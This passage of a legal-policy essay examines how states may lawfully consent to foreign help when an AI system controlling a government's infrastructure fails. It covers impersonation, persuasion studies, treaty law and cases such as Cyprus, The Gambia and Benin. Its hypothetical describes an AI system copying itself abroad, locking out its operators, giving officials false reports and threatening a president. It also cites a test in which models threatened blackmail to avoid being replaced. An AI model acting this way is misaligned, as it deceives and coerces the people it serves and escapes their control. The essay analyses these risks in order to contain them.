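An AI system may copy itself elsewhere in minutes, while a cabinet needs hours to meet, which is a good reason to write some urgent steps into the original permission. If the team sees the system sending out copies of itself, for example, the permission could let them cut a data centre's outside links for twelve hours without asking. That step is quick to reverse and works much like one of Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers. Switching off the grid is different because people may die before anyone can turn it back on, and the team should not do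 it under a permission signed for something else.

The specialists may also have to leave while the system is contained but still intact, so the permission should name the official who must sign before anyone reconnects it.

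## A government influenced by the AI it needs help against

Requiring signed permission for each step of a foreign team's work protects a state only if the official who signs understands what is happening. In the example state, officials get their letters, damage reports and legal advice through the system that has failed. The president and cabinet may be in office, reachable and in agreement, and still approve keeping the system running when they meant to stop it.

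An AI system could influence a government by forging messages, giving officials false information, persuading leaders, or drafting the papers and advice they rely on. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others, and the law of consent treats them very differently.

### Forged messages

Impersonation of officials is already common. In June 2025 someone used an AI-generated voice to pose as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers. A State Department cable described the attempt as unsophisticated and unsuccessful. Other attempts have worked. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a Zoom call in which a fake prime minister of Singapore helped to defraud a man of US$3.8 million. Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026) reports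 that Mexican authorities arrested a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán in October 2026. They accuse him of using AI-cloned voices to extort judges, governors and employees of the presidency.

People appear to have run all these schemes, using AI as a tool. An AI system that already held a government's signing keys and years of its correspondence would have an easier task, because it could produce a real signature instead of imitating a voice. Forgery is still the simplest of the four for the law to handle, because a forged request is not the state's request. A diplomat can usually expose the forgery by meeting the supposed sender alone.

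### False information

Meeting the president in person doesn't help if the president sincerely believes something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily AI can mislead people. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model changed beliefs substantially in both directions, and participants rated it as more informative when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it.

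In the same experiments, later corrections reversed the false beliefs, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at spreading them. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. But a government cannot count on such safeguards in a system that has stopped following instructions.

Participants could at least doubt what the model told them, but a minister who reads that a substation has burned out may have no reason to doubt it. Britain's Post Office scandal shows how long officials can trust a faulty computer record. Accounting software called Horizon reported shortfalls in branches where no money was missing, and between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in Post Office branches. Nobody had designed Horizon to deceive, and many of the accused had protested from the start.

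Chin and colleagues call this part of control "sensing" and note that it can fail because information is distorted, too coarse or too late. A cabinet can cope with all three problems if it has another source of information. In the example state, that might be a grid worker who reads the meters by hand and telephones from a neighbour's house across the border.

### Persuasion of voters and of leaders

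It is harder to judge whether an AI system could talk a leader into a bad decision, because researchers have tested persuasion on members of the public rather than leaders. Two 2026 studies seem at first to disagree.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved opinions about 14 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them for hours. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional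 canvassers did.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner said something false.

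Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

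The covert campaign was weak partly because people rarely encountered it. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never heard the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. People with more openings heard the argument more often but were no more persuaded. The group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

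The two studies are compatible, since AI can be very persuasive in conversation even if people rarely have such conversations with it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that superhuman results in experiments have not led to persuasion in the real world. That is a fair challenge to fears about elections, but outsiders would find it much harder to see AI's influence on one president's decision.

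Several things that protected the American voters would not protect a leader. A president who asks the failing system how to respond to the failure has raised the subject himself, so the exchange is more like the 14-minute debate than eight weeks of passing mentions. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a president could sign a decision long before the effect faded. Few leaders also have a settled opinion on whether to reconnect a data centre that would help them resist persuasion.

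Other differences make leaders harder to persuade. Their advisers disagree with one another, and their rivals have reason to expose their mistakes. The AI advantage in the British experiments was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and Velez and colleagues note that politically engaged people tend to be the hardest to persuade. The participants were also talking to strangers about issues they did not have to decide, whereas a president's chief of staff may have earned his trust over twenty years.

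Neither study can predict what one president would do, because both measure averages over large groups. False information is probably the greater danger for a leader with good advisers, since it can mislead the advisers too.

### Drafting and advice

Governments increasingly write with AI, although the extent is hard to measure. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, collected 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. They used a commercial AI-text detector to compare documents from 2021, before chatbots were widespread, with documents from 2024 to April 2026. The detector flagged almost nothing from 2021, but it flagged an average of 7 percent of the text in the Chinese documents from 2026 and 5 percent in the American ones. The signs of AI writing were statistically significant in four of the ten sources.

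In the United States, the highest scores for AI writing came from an army journal and news about military research, while releases from the White House science office showed no sign of it. In China, signs of AI writing were stronger closer to policymaking. The internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules for generative AI, scored 13 percent.

These figures measure influence poorly. Detectors make mistakes, writers can evade them, and the Chinese scores have had little independent checking. A program that corrects a clerk's grammar may leave more detectable traces than one that selects the three options a minister sees. The study also did not cover the confidential briefings that matter most in a crisis.

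Albania has publicly gone furthest in giving an AI a role in government. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI assistant on the government's services website, as a minister in charge of public procurement. His government did not explain how humans would oversee Diella, and the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human was still legally accountable for it. If Diella generated a request for foreign troops, another state would have no good reason to treat the request as Albania's.

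Dependence makes the other kinds of influence more effective. In the example state, the same system prepares the damage report, the legal opinion on it and the summary of what dissenting officials think. A minister who asks for a second opinion may therefore unknowingly get it from the same system.

### How far the defects of consent reach

The Vienna Convention's rules on fraud and corruption are of little use against an AI system, because they apply only when another negotiating state is responsible for the fraud or corruption. The example state's system controls public payments, so it could in principle pay a minister to sign. That would be a bribe in the ordinary sense, but Article 50 would not cover it unless the neighbour had arranged it.

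The neighbour's own conduct could still amount to fraud. If its intelligence service altered the AI to recommend an invitation, the neighbour committed the deceit and the AI was only its tool. The case is harder if the neighbour notices false damage figures in the request and says nothing, because silence about someone else's mistake is not clearly fraud. Repeating those figures in the agreement it drafts would be much closer to fraud.

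Error fits false information better because it requires no wrongdoer. Suppose the cabinet invites 150 soldiers because the system falsely reports that armed men have seized a substation. The mistake concerns a fact that was the main reason for consenting, so the example state could argue that the mistake invalidated its consent.

The government would struggle to plead error because it chose to rely on the system, and a state cannot plead an error that it helped to cause or had reason to suspect. In 1962 the International Court of Justice rejected such a plea by Thailand over a map that placed the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia. Thailand, then called Siam, had asked French officers to map the border because it lacked the means to do so itself, and its officials accepted the result without protest. A government that trusts an AI report on Sunday, before anything has gone wrong, has a good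 answer to the same objection. Its answer is weak if it trusts the system on Wednesday, after the system has locked out its own operators, unless the government had no other source and said so at the time.

Bad legal advice is a further problem, because the convention does not cover errors of law. If the AI system wrongly told the president that parliament did not need to vote on foreign troops, he might argue that this was an error of fact, since international courts have traditionally treated a country's own laws as facts. But few judges would sympathise, because a president is expected to know his country's constitution.

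The rule on coercion of a representative covers more cases than the rule on fraud, because Article 51 does not say who must make the threat. AI systems can make such threats. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several companies worked as an email assistant at a fictional company, and many threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the results do not show how often this would happen in practice.

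If a president signs because the system threatens to publish his medical records, the wording of Article 51 covers his case. A lawyer for the helping state could object that the convention governs dealings between states, and that its drafters were thinking of threats by governments. The better reading is that Article 51 applies, because it protects the official's freedom to decide, and a threat removes that freedom no matter who makes it.

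Article 51 does not cover lies, flattery or one-sided advice. Article 52, on coercion of the state as a whole, does not cover the power cuts either, because the UN Charter's ban on force applies only to states.

Persuasion alone does not make a state's consent defective. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The law makes a similar distinction, since a state remains bound by a foolish agreement that someone talked it into. This distinction will be hard to apply to a long AI briefing in which thirty claims are true and seven are false. The state would have to show that one of the false claims was an essential basis of its decision.

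Dependence on AI drafting is not a defect either, because an official who signs a draft adopts it, whoever or whatever wrote it. The convention is therefore least useful where an AI system has shaped a decision gradually, without any single lie or threat.

### Coercion as control

The example state's government has lost control of its payments and electricity, so it seems to have been coerced. The ban on intervention applies only to coercive interference. In *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law*, Milanovic (2023) argues that coercion takes two forms, extortion and control. In extortion, one state makes a demand and threatens or inflicts harm to get its way. In control, a state deprives another of the ability to carry out its own choices, without necessarily demanding anything. This wider idea of coercion comes close to describing the example government's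 position.

Milanovic's main example of coercion as control is secretly changing the vote count in another country's election. This puts no pressure on that country's leaders, and it works best if they never find out. He therefore concludes that a state can be coerced without knowing it.

He acknowledges that neither courts nor governments have clearly separated the two forms. But states already accept that some acts, such as supporting rebels or recognising a breakaway region too soon, are unlawful intervention even without a demand. Under New Zealand's official position, these acts include cyber activity that deliberately disables another state's electricity network or financial system.

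The failing AI system has done just that, but it has not broken the ban on intervention, which protects states from one another and so binds only states. The ban does not cover armed groups or companies unless international law treats their acts as a state's. An AI system is even further outside the ban, because it has no legal duties to breach and no means of paying compensation. If a foreign government were directing the system, that government would be responsible, and the example state could complain even if it discovered the interference years later.

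Defining coercion as control also limits would-be rescuers. A neighbour that switches off the payment system without permission takes a decision that belongs to the example state, even if it demands nothing in return. The neighbour could reply that it wanted to give control back, but that defence depends on whether coercion requires intent, which New Zealand accepts and Milanovic considers unsettled. Good intentions would be a weaker answer to a complaint about sovereignty, because a state can generally violate another's sovereignty without meaning to.

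### Whether to take officials at their word

Other states normally treat what a president or foreign minister says as the state's own position, without asking who influenced it. They have good reasons to keep doing so in an AI crisis. Leaders have always relied on biased advisers and mistaken reports, so if outsiders could ignore a decision because its maker was under some influence, they could ignore almost any decision they disliked. AI would make this excuse easy to use, since a state that received an unwelcome letter could cite an AI-text detector and claim that a machine had written it. In 1956 the Soviet Union had to produce a rival Hungarian government to get around Imre Nagy. If influence had been an accepted reason to ignore a leader, it could have simply claimed that Nagy was no longer thinking for himself.

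A government can also lose control of some things and keep control of others. Chin and colleagues, writing about control in general, note that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at higher ones. A cabinet that cannot run its own power grid may still be able to decide whom to ask for help.

One reason to set the presumption aside is that a government's usual checks can fail together. Ministers, civil servants, journalists and parliament normally catch its mistakes, but they may all miss one if they get their information from the same failing system. The law already considers whether a signatory was threatened, and it seems arbitrary to ignore a system that controls everything the signatory reads. Following a corrupted instruction could also kill people.

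The best compromise is to let a state that suspects manipulation decline an invitation, accept only part of it, or wait for confirmation, since it needs nobody's consent to stay out. It should not rely on its own suspicions to enter or remain against a government's stated wishes. This rule will sometimes leave a manipulated government without help it badly needs, but the alternative would leave the decision to an outside state with troops ready to intervene.

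No institution is responsible for certifying that a government is free of AI influence. A country's own institutions should decide whether theirs is, under whatever procedure the constitution has for an incapable president or a cabinet that has lost parliament's confidence. If they cannot, the Security Council could act.

### Force against a threat that a state cannot stop

Outsiders who cannot get reliable consent will look for a legal ground that doesn't need it. Some states claim a right to use force in self-defence against an armed group in another country if that country is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the group. The United States relied on this claim in Syria in 2014. Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* finds that South Africa used the same reasoning to justify its action in Zambia in 1980, as did Israel in Lebanon in 1981 and Turkey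 in Iraq in 1996. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks traces the claim to the older law of neutrality, but it remains controversial.

The "unwilling or unable" doctrine would be attractive in an AI crisis. Writers on the doctrine treat a lack of resources to deal with a threat as a sign of inability, and few governments could defeat a system that already runs their networks. A government's silence or confusion, which normally keeps foreign troops out, would become part of the argument for sending them.

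The claim still requires an actual or imminent armed attack on the state that uses force. Power cuts and missing pensions inside the example state are not an attack on its neighbour. If the system shut down the neighbour's hospitals and killed patients, the damage might be serious enough, since many lawyers accept that a cyber operation with such effects can be an armed attack. But Terranova is about armed groups that use AI as a weapon, and applying the doctrine to an AI system with no group behind it would extend an already disputed rule. The neighbour would also have to show that force was necessary, which would be difficult if it could protect itself by cutting a few cables on its own territory.

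Terranova argues that states should drop the word "unable" from the doctrine where emerging technologies such as AI are involved. She predicts that the least developed countries will be the least able to stop armed groups from using AI weapons on their territory, and would therefore be the most exposed to foreign force. An attacked state could fairly object that it cannot be expected to endure attacks because its neighbour means well. Much of this conflict disappears if the neighbour's government can speak, because a government that is willing but unable to stop the attacks can invite help. The case is harder if the government cannot speak at all. The attacked state might then have a defensible claim if the attack was severe and continuing and the state could not stop it from its own side of the border.

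Another argument starts from the duties of the state that refuses help. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which calls for preventive action against serious or irreversible harm even when the science is uncertain. This duty concerns the regulation of AI development, and even a clear breach of it would not permit other states to send in troops.

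An international duty to contain a dangerous AI system could make diplomatic and economic pressure on a state easier to justify. The ban on intervention protects only matters that a state may decide freely, and Milanovic observes that international obligations reduce that freedom. But he also counts a matter as protected if the state has any discretion left, and a state with this duty would normally still be free to choose who helps it.

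### Three manipulated decisions in the example state

Suppose the president signs a genuine request for the forty specialists and asks them to begin by restoring the data centres' outside network links. The system has reported that hospitals need the links to order blood. The neighbour's engineers fear that reconnecting would let the system copy itself abroad. The neighbour cannot annul the request, but it can decline that task and ask for a new decision. Its diplomat should bring an independent engineer and written statements from hospital directors, and meet the president in a room without computers. The engineers could also ask the system the same questions from several accounts and compare its answers with readings taken by hand. A correction may well work, as it did in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. If the president then signs a new request on paper, the specialists can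 enter on its terms. If the specialists had restored the links before anyone discovered the falsehood, the president could declare that his consent rested on an error. The specialists should stop and ask his permission to disconnect the links.

A manipulated refusal leaves the neighbour with fewer options. The cabinet votes nine to six to reject all foreign help after reading false claims, produced by the system, that the grid will recover by Sunday and that the specialists plan to steal the tax records. Error and coercion can invalidate a state's consent, but invalidating a refusal does not create consent. The six ministers who lost the vote cannot invite anyone on their own authority. They can take the evidence to parliament, which may be able to replace the cabinet, and grid workers can testify that no recovery is under way. The neighbour may send the cabinet its own evidence on paper,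 publish the specialists' instructions and offer to let UN observers accompany them. It may also deliver generators and medicine to the border for anyone who needs them, cut network links on its own side, and ask the Security Council to act. It may not send in the specialists or the soldiers, even if it is sure that the nine ministers were deceived.

Now suppose the cabinet did invite the specialists and soldiers, and they have disconnected one data centre. An hour before they are due to disconnect the second, the president orders them out of the country because the system has given him a false report that they caused the previous night's blackout. The team should stop work at once and send someone to confirm the order with him in person, taking a paper log of what they did and when. If he repeats the order, they have to leave, even if he still believes the report. Under Article 48, only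 the mistaken state can invoke an error, so a foreign team cannot do so on the president's behalf. Parliament could overrule him if the constitution allows it.

The answer may change if the president says that the system has threatened to harm his daughter unless the team leaves. A coerced agreement has no legal effect, and there is a reasonable argument that a coerced withdrawal of consent has none either. But an intervening army could easily invent such a threat as an excuse to stay. The team should therefore rely on the threat only if the president, or another official with authority to invite them, confirms it to a UN official or another witness from outside the neighbour's government. Otherwise they should leave. They can refuse to reconnect the first data centre before leaving, unless they promised to, because consent permits them to act without obliging them to.

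## The Gambia, Benin and Cyprus: regional pacts and consent given in advance

A government whose AI system has failed may be unable to decide whether to ask for help, or may base its decision on the system's false reports. It could avoid some of this danger by consenting to outside help beforehand, while its ministers can still meet and check what they read. This is called advance consent, in which a state accepts by treaty that others may intervene later if stated conditions arise. Turkey relied on such a treaty when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and West African leaders cited two regional treaties when they helped Benin's government survive a coup attempt in December 2025. But the government in office when the crisis comes may not want the intervention that an earlier one agreed to.

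### Who may act, and when

Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960 under a constitution that divided power between its Greek majority and Turkish minority. In the Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed this settlement, and Cyprus promised to avoid both partition and union with another state. If anyone broke these terms, the guarantors had to consult each other. If they could not act together, Article IV let each act alone with the "sole aim" of restoring the settlement.

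On 15 July 1974 the Cypriot National Guard, led by Greek officers, overthrew President Makarios and installed Nikos Sampson, who had campaigned for union with Greece. Turkey's prime minister flew to London to consult, Britain declined to act jointly, and Turkish troops landed on 20 July. Just Security's *An International Law Assessment of ECOWAS' Threat to Use Force in Niger* recounts that Turkey claimed a "legal right" to intervene militarily under Article IV. Cyprus had argued since the 1960s that the word "action" in that article did not include force.

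Even if Turkey read the treaty correctly, its case was much weaker by August. Sampson resigned on 23 July, and the speaker of parliament took over, as the constitution provided. Turkey attacked again on 14 August and ended up holding more than a third of the island. It never restored the 1960 settlement, and the partition that the treaty prohibited has lasted ever since.

The African treaties followed the wars and massacres of the 1990s. They give the decision to intervene to an organisation, so that a single neighbour cannot make it alone. The main ones are the Lomé Protocol, a 1999 security protocol of the West African bloc ECOWAS, and the African Union's founding act of 2000.

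| Provision | Trigger | Who decides | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Guarantee, Article IV | A breach of the 1960 settlement in Cyprus | The three guarantors together or, failing that, any one of them | Consultation first, and the sole aim of restoring the settlement |
| African Union act, Article 4(h) | War crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity | The assembly of heads of state | Does not cover coups |
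| African Union act, Article 4(j) | A member's request for help to restore peace and security | The member asks and the Union responds | Requires a request at the time |
| Lomé Protocol, Article 25 | Includes internal conflict that threatens a humanitarian disaster, and the actual or attempted overthrow of an elected government | ECOWAS's own bodies | ECOWAS must inform the UN |

Article 4(j) covers an ordinary invitation, made to the Union instead of a neighbour. Article 4(h) lets the assembly act against a member's wishes. Lieblich points out that under the Union's 2002 security protocol, a state involved in a conflict cannot vote when the Peace and Security Council discusses that conflict. In December 2015 the council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, gave the government 96 hours to accept it, and said it would otherwise recommend using Article 4(h). Burundi refused. The heads of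 state met the following month and did not send the force.

The Lomé Protocol is the broadest of these treaties. Its list of triggers ends with any other situation that the bloc's Mediation and Security Council chooses, so a blackout caused by an AI system could qualify if enough members agreed. But a state that accepts such a clause can hardly foresee which situations its consent will cover.

Article 53 of the UN Charter also requires Security Council authorisation before a regional body takes enforcement action. Neither African treaty expressly says it is subject to this requirement. Southern Africa's 2003 defence pact is more cautious, as Lieblich explains. Assistance requires a member's request or consent, unless the region's leaders decide otherwise with the Council's authorisation.

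### The Gambia: an elected president without a country to run

Yahya Jammeh had ruled The Gambia for 22 years when he lost the election of December 2016 to Adama Barrow. He conceded on television but changed his mind a week later. Barrow went to Senegal for safety, and ECOWAS put troops on standby. On 19 January 2017, when Jammeh's term was due to end, Barrow took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Dakar and asked ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN for support.

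The Security Council adopted Resolution 2337 the same day. It endorsed the regional organisations' recognition of Barrow and backed ECOWAS's efforts to uphold the election result, "by political means first". Bolivia and Uruguay said the resolution did not authorise force. Senegalese troops crossed the border within hours, then paused while mediators talked to Jammeh. He left the country on 21 January, and the regional force did not have to fight.

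Barrow controlled no ministry and no territory when he asked for help, so he would have struggled to show that he was the government under the usual test of effective control. The democratic view, which Kritsiotis and colleagues include among four main theories of invitation, holds that winning an election can make up for a lack of control. Fox, in the volume he edited with Kritsiotis and Corten, limits this view to governments or rebel groups that won elections that credible international observers have verified as free and fair.

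The argument for the democratic view starts from the purpose of the effective control test. Wippman calls control a rough proxy for a link between the government and the people it claims to represent. A fair election is better evidence of that link than a loyal army. Fernandez (2019), in *Re-examining the Dimensions of External Forcible Interventions in Internal Conflicts*, reports the complaint that the control test lets any home-grown government that holds the country grant or refuse consent, even if nobody voted for it. He also gives the main objection to using legitimacy instead, which is that international law has no agreed standard for which government is legitimate, so outsiders can choose the one they like.

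An election may count for little without wider support, as in Panama. General Manuel Noriega had annulled Guillermo Endara's apparent election victory, and in December 1989 Endara took the oath on an American military base as the United States invaded. Wippman notes that few states gave Endara's consent any legal weight, and the UN General Assembly called the invasion a flagrant violation of international law. When the Security Council authorised force to restore Haiti's elected president in 1994, it relied on its own powers under the Charter. Several members mentioned the president's consent, but none said it was enough.

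Barrow's position was stronger than Endara's because the African Union, ECOWAS and the Security Council had all recognised him, and his opponent had already conceded once. The army chief had also said that his men would not fight. The Gambian case is good evidence that a verified election counts when independent bodies agree on the winner. It is weaker evidence that an election is enough by itself, and it does little to justify the threats ECOWAS made before Barrow took office on 19 January.

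This gives some support to an elected government that an AI failure has locked out of its own ministries. But if the failing system also counted the votes, the count would not prove who won, and observers would need the paper ballots.

### Benin: two requests in one day

Before dawn on 7 December 2025, mutinous soldiers attacked the homes of senior officers in Benin. They then fought the Republican Guard at President Patrice Talon's residence, failed to capture him, seized the state television station and announced that they had removed him from office.

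State House's *President Tinubu Commends Nigeria's Armed Forces for Protecting Democracy in Benin Republic* (2025), the Nigerian presidency's statement that day, reports two requests from Benin's government. In the first, the foreign ministry asked for immediate air support in a note verbale, a formal diplomatic note. In the second, Benin asked for Nigerian aircraft to carry out surveillance and rapid intervention under Beninese coordination, and for ground troops "strictly for missions approved by the Beninese Command authority". Premium Times' *Inside Details of Nigeria's Military Operation That Foiled Coup in Benin Republic* (2025) reports that Talon himself sought the help. The two accounts are compatible, because a foreign ministry normally writes on its president's behalf.

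The Nigerian statement gives no times for the requests or the first air strike, so the interval between them is unclear. The first attack of the coup attempt came shortly after two in the morning. The interior minister said at about eleven that the coup had failed. Before the day ended, Nigeria's defence chief said that all the requests had been met and ground troops were in Benin, so the whole sequence took less than 22 hours. *Nigerian airstrikes helped foil coup attempt, Benin says* (Dzirutwe, Corey-Boulet and Adjoha, 2025) cites a government account that the strikes immobilised armoured vehicles and killed nobody.

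That evening ECOWAS ordered part of its standby force to Benin, with troops from Ghana, Ivory Coast, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, according to DW's *Benin* (2025). The bloc cited the Lomé Protocol as its legal basis (Atlantic Post's *ECOWAS orders standby force to Benin after failed coup attempt* (2025)). Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, cited both the invitation and a different ECOWAS agreement, on democracy and good governance. Because a sitting government had asked for help, nobody needed to show that either treaty would have justified the deployment without a request.

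Benin's invitation was good in most respects. It came from a government still in office, named the tasks and kept foreign troops under local command, although the published extracts contain no end date. An AI crisis could make the same procedure much riskier. If the ministry's AI system drafts and signs its letters, as in the example state, a correctly formatted note verbale is weak evidence that the government consented.

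Nigeria also had to satisfy its own constitution, which normally requires the Senate to approve combat missions abroad beforehand but allows an exception for imminent threats to national security. The Senate approved the deployment on 9 December, two days after the troops went in. In Dubawa's *Can Nigerian President deploy military to another country without the Senate's approval*, one lawyer suggests that deploying troops without prior approval could justify removing a president, while another points to Nigeria's responsibilities within ECOWAS. A state that expects to help within hours should settle in advance whether its own law requires prior approval.

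A treaty that permits help does not guarantee it. When soldiers overthrew Guinea-Bissau's president in late November 2025, Nigeria condemned the coup but did not use force to reverse it. Nigeria was quick to help neighbouring Benin, partly because it had strong reasons of its own. Obasi suggests in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria* that Tinubu wanted to restore Nigeria's standing after failing to reverse the 2023 coup in Niger, and to protect trade and cooperation against jihadists.

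### Whether a later government can take the promise back

After the coup in Niger, it was unclear whether consent given in advance by treaty survived a junta's objection, a question that Benin's request avoided. Niger had given such consent in 1999 by accepting the Lomé Protocol. On 26 July 2023 soldiers detained President Mohamed Bazoum. ECOWAS threatened force if they did not reinstate him within a week, and later ordered its standby force to deploy, but it never invaded. Bazoum published an appeal for international help in the Washington Post without clearly asking for troops, and the junta rejected any intervention.

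The American scholar Brad Roth would say that a treaty giving consent in advance was never enough, because "past consent is no consent". On this view, a people must be free to choose its political future at the time of the intervention, and a treaty signed by an earlier government cannot give that choice to foreigners. The Institut de Droit International requires a fresh request, which leads to much the same result.

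An analysis in Just Security takes the middle position that advance consent can justify intervention by itself until the state revokes it. If states always had to make a fresh request, the African clauses would have no legal effect, and their drafters can hardly have intended that. The right to revoke lets a state refuse an intervention it no longer wants. The analysis acknowledges that advance consent can be abused and that states have been reluctant to rely on it alone.

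These positions lead to opposite results when a government is silent, as when the example state's cabinet cannot meet. Roth and the Institut would keep foreign troops out, whereas Just Security would let them in under a treaty that nobody has revoked. Just Security's position is more useful in an emergency, but it endangers the state, because a neighbour that wanted to stay would benefit if the cabinet never managed to meet.

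Most scholars in this debate agree that a government in power can revoke consent given in advance by treaty. Yoram Dinstein reasons that the ban on force is a peremptory norm, so a treaty cannot override it once the government withdraws its consent. Wippman thinks the state's will at the moment of intervention should prevail over its will when it signed the treaty. Lieblich adds that if the right to withdraw consent overrides the treaty, it must also override any withdrawal procedure in the treaty.

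The disagreement is mostly about exceptions. The American lawyer Tom Farer imagined a pact between Caribbean democracies and members of the NATO alliance. Under it, if someone seized power unconstitutionally, the other parties could intervene at the request of the ousted leaders or, if nobody could reach them, by a two-thirds vote. Farer thought this would be lawful because the state had agreed to it in advance. Wippman accepts that usurpers should not be able to revoke the state's consent on their own before they have consolidated control, or while other states still recognise the old government. That limit is sensible in the first days of a coup, but much less so after a year.

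A power-sharing state may be another exception. Wippman argues that the Cypriot government could not withdraw from the Treaty of Guarantee's intervention clause unless both communities agreed, since the clause existed to protect each from the other. Some scholars suggest that a government that fails to protect its people from atrocities loses the right to revoke its consent. Lieblich finds this worth exploring, but UN members agreed in 2005 that the use of force to provide that protection should go through the Security Council.

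A treaty probably cannot authorise force over the objection of the government that actually represents the state, unless the UN Security Council approves. The African Union's retreat over Burundi fits this view, although the heads of state may just have wanted to avoid a war. If usurpers object, the legal case for intervening rests mainly on the finding that they are not the government. The treaty then supplies consent that the real government has not revoked, which helps if its leaders are in prison and cannot write a clear request.

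States can still agree on an orderly departure. In 1967 Egypt told UN peacekeepers to leave, although it had apparently accepted ten years earlier that they would stay until both sides thought their task complete. The Secretary-General withdrew them, and Egypt and Israel were at war within weeks. Wippman suggests interpreting the right to revoke consent as requiring reasonable notice. Even a few hours' notice could save lives if the departing engineers were running a power grid by hand.

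### Agreements ready before an AI crisis

Chatham House, a London research institute, has proposed that governments prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements for AI crises. Its model is an American-led draft to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of climate-warming gases. That draft was ready years before states agreed on it in 2016. Countries would settle the scope, main obligations and technical language beforehand, then choose modules to suit the crisis. Existing bodies would enforce the agreement where possible.

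The institute also wants allied countries to form rapid-response teams that diagnose the threat and help contain it. It suggests basing them in the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, because the institutes already share research and have agreements with AI companies. The teams could build on trust within groups such as the European Union or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Within each country, emergency powers would take effect automatically under defined conditions and remain subject to courts and public scrutiny.

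Much of this would save time in the example state, where nobody knows which engineers to call. But a draft counts as consent only once someone with authority adopts it. Chatham House would leave enforcement, cost-sharing and "sovereignty limitations" until states approve the agreement, because early talks are easier without them. That may be good diplomacy, but it postpones deciding who can let a foreign team into the country. If the crisis comes first, the disabled government will have to sign the draft. Also, teams drawn from allies suit only countries whose close allies have AI expertise, and many countries have no such allies.

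### A clause for the example state

No known treaty gives advance consent to foreign help against a failing AI system, so anyone drafting such a clause has to draw on cases about coups and civil wars. Suppose that a year before the failure, the example state's parliament approves a treaty with three nearby countries and deposits it with the UN.

The trigger should be a set of facts that outsiders can check. The treaty could require, for example, that operators have been locked out of the AI system for twelve hours and that either a quarter of all districts have lost power or payments between banks have stopped. Grid operators across the border would notice the power loss, and foreign banks would notice the halted payments. At least two of the three partners must agree that the conditions are met, so that no partner can decide alone, as one guarantor could in Cyprus. An AI system with access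 to the treaty could keep the outages just below the threshold, and a partner could sabotage the grid to push them above it. Raising the threshold would make such sabotage harder but would let the AI system cause more outages without meeting the conditions. Below the threshold, the government could still issue an ordinary invitation.

Parliament should name five deputies by office, spread across the country and abroad, and let any two act together if the president and cabinet are out of reach. Benin's mutineers abducted the army's chief of staff and another senior officer, so deputies who all worked in one building might be seized together. The deputies could only confirm that the trigger had been met and admit the team. Their request would also meet the Institut's demand for fresh consent, so the team would not have to treat the government's silence as consent. The arrangement could fail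 if an ambitious deputy used it against the president, much as Czechoslovak hardliners tried to use an invitation against Dubček in 1968. If the list were published, attackers could also use it to choose whom to kidnap.

Each deputy would authenticate a request offline, with a paper code in a sealed envelope and a face-to-face meeting with a partner's diplomat, because an impostor could fake a video call, as one did with Senator Cardin. A second code, which looks valid but signals that someone is threatening the deputy, would offer some protection against coercion. The codes would be useless if anyone had photographed them or typed them into a ministry computer, and a deputy might lose the envelope. The partners should therefore test the procedure every year.

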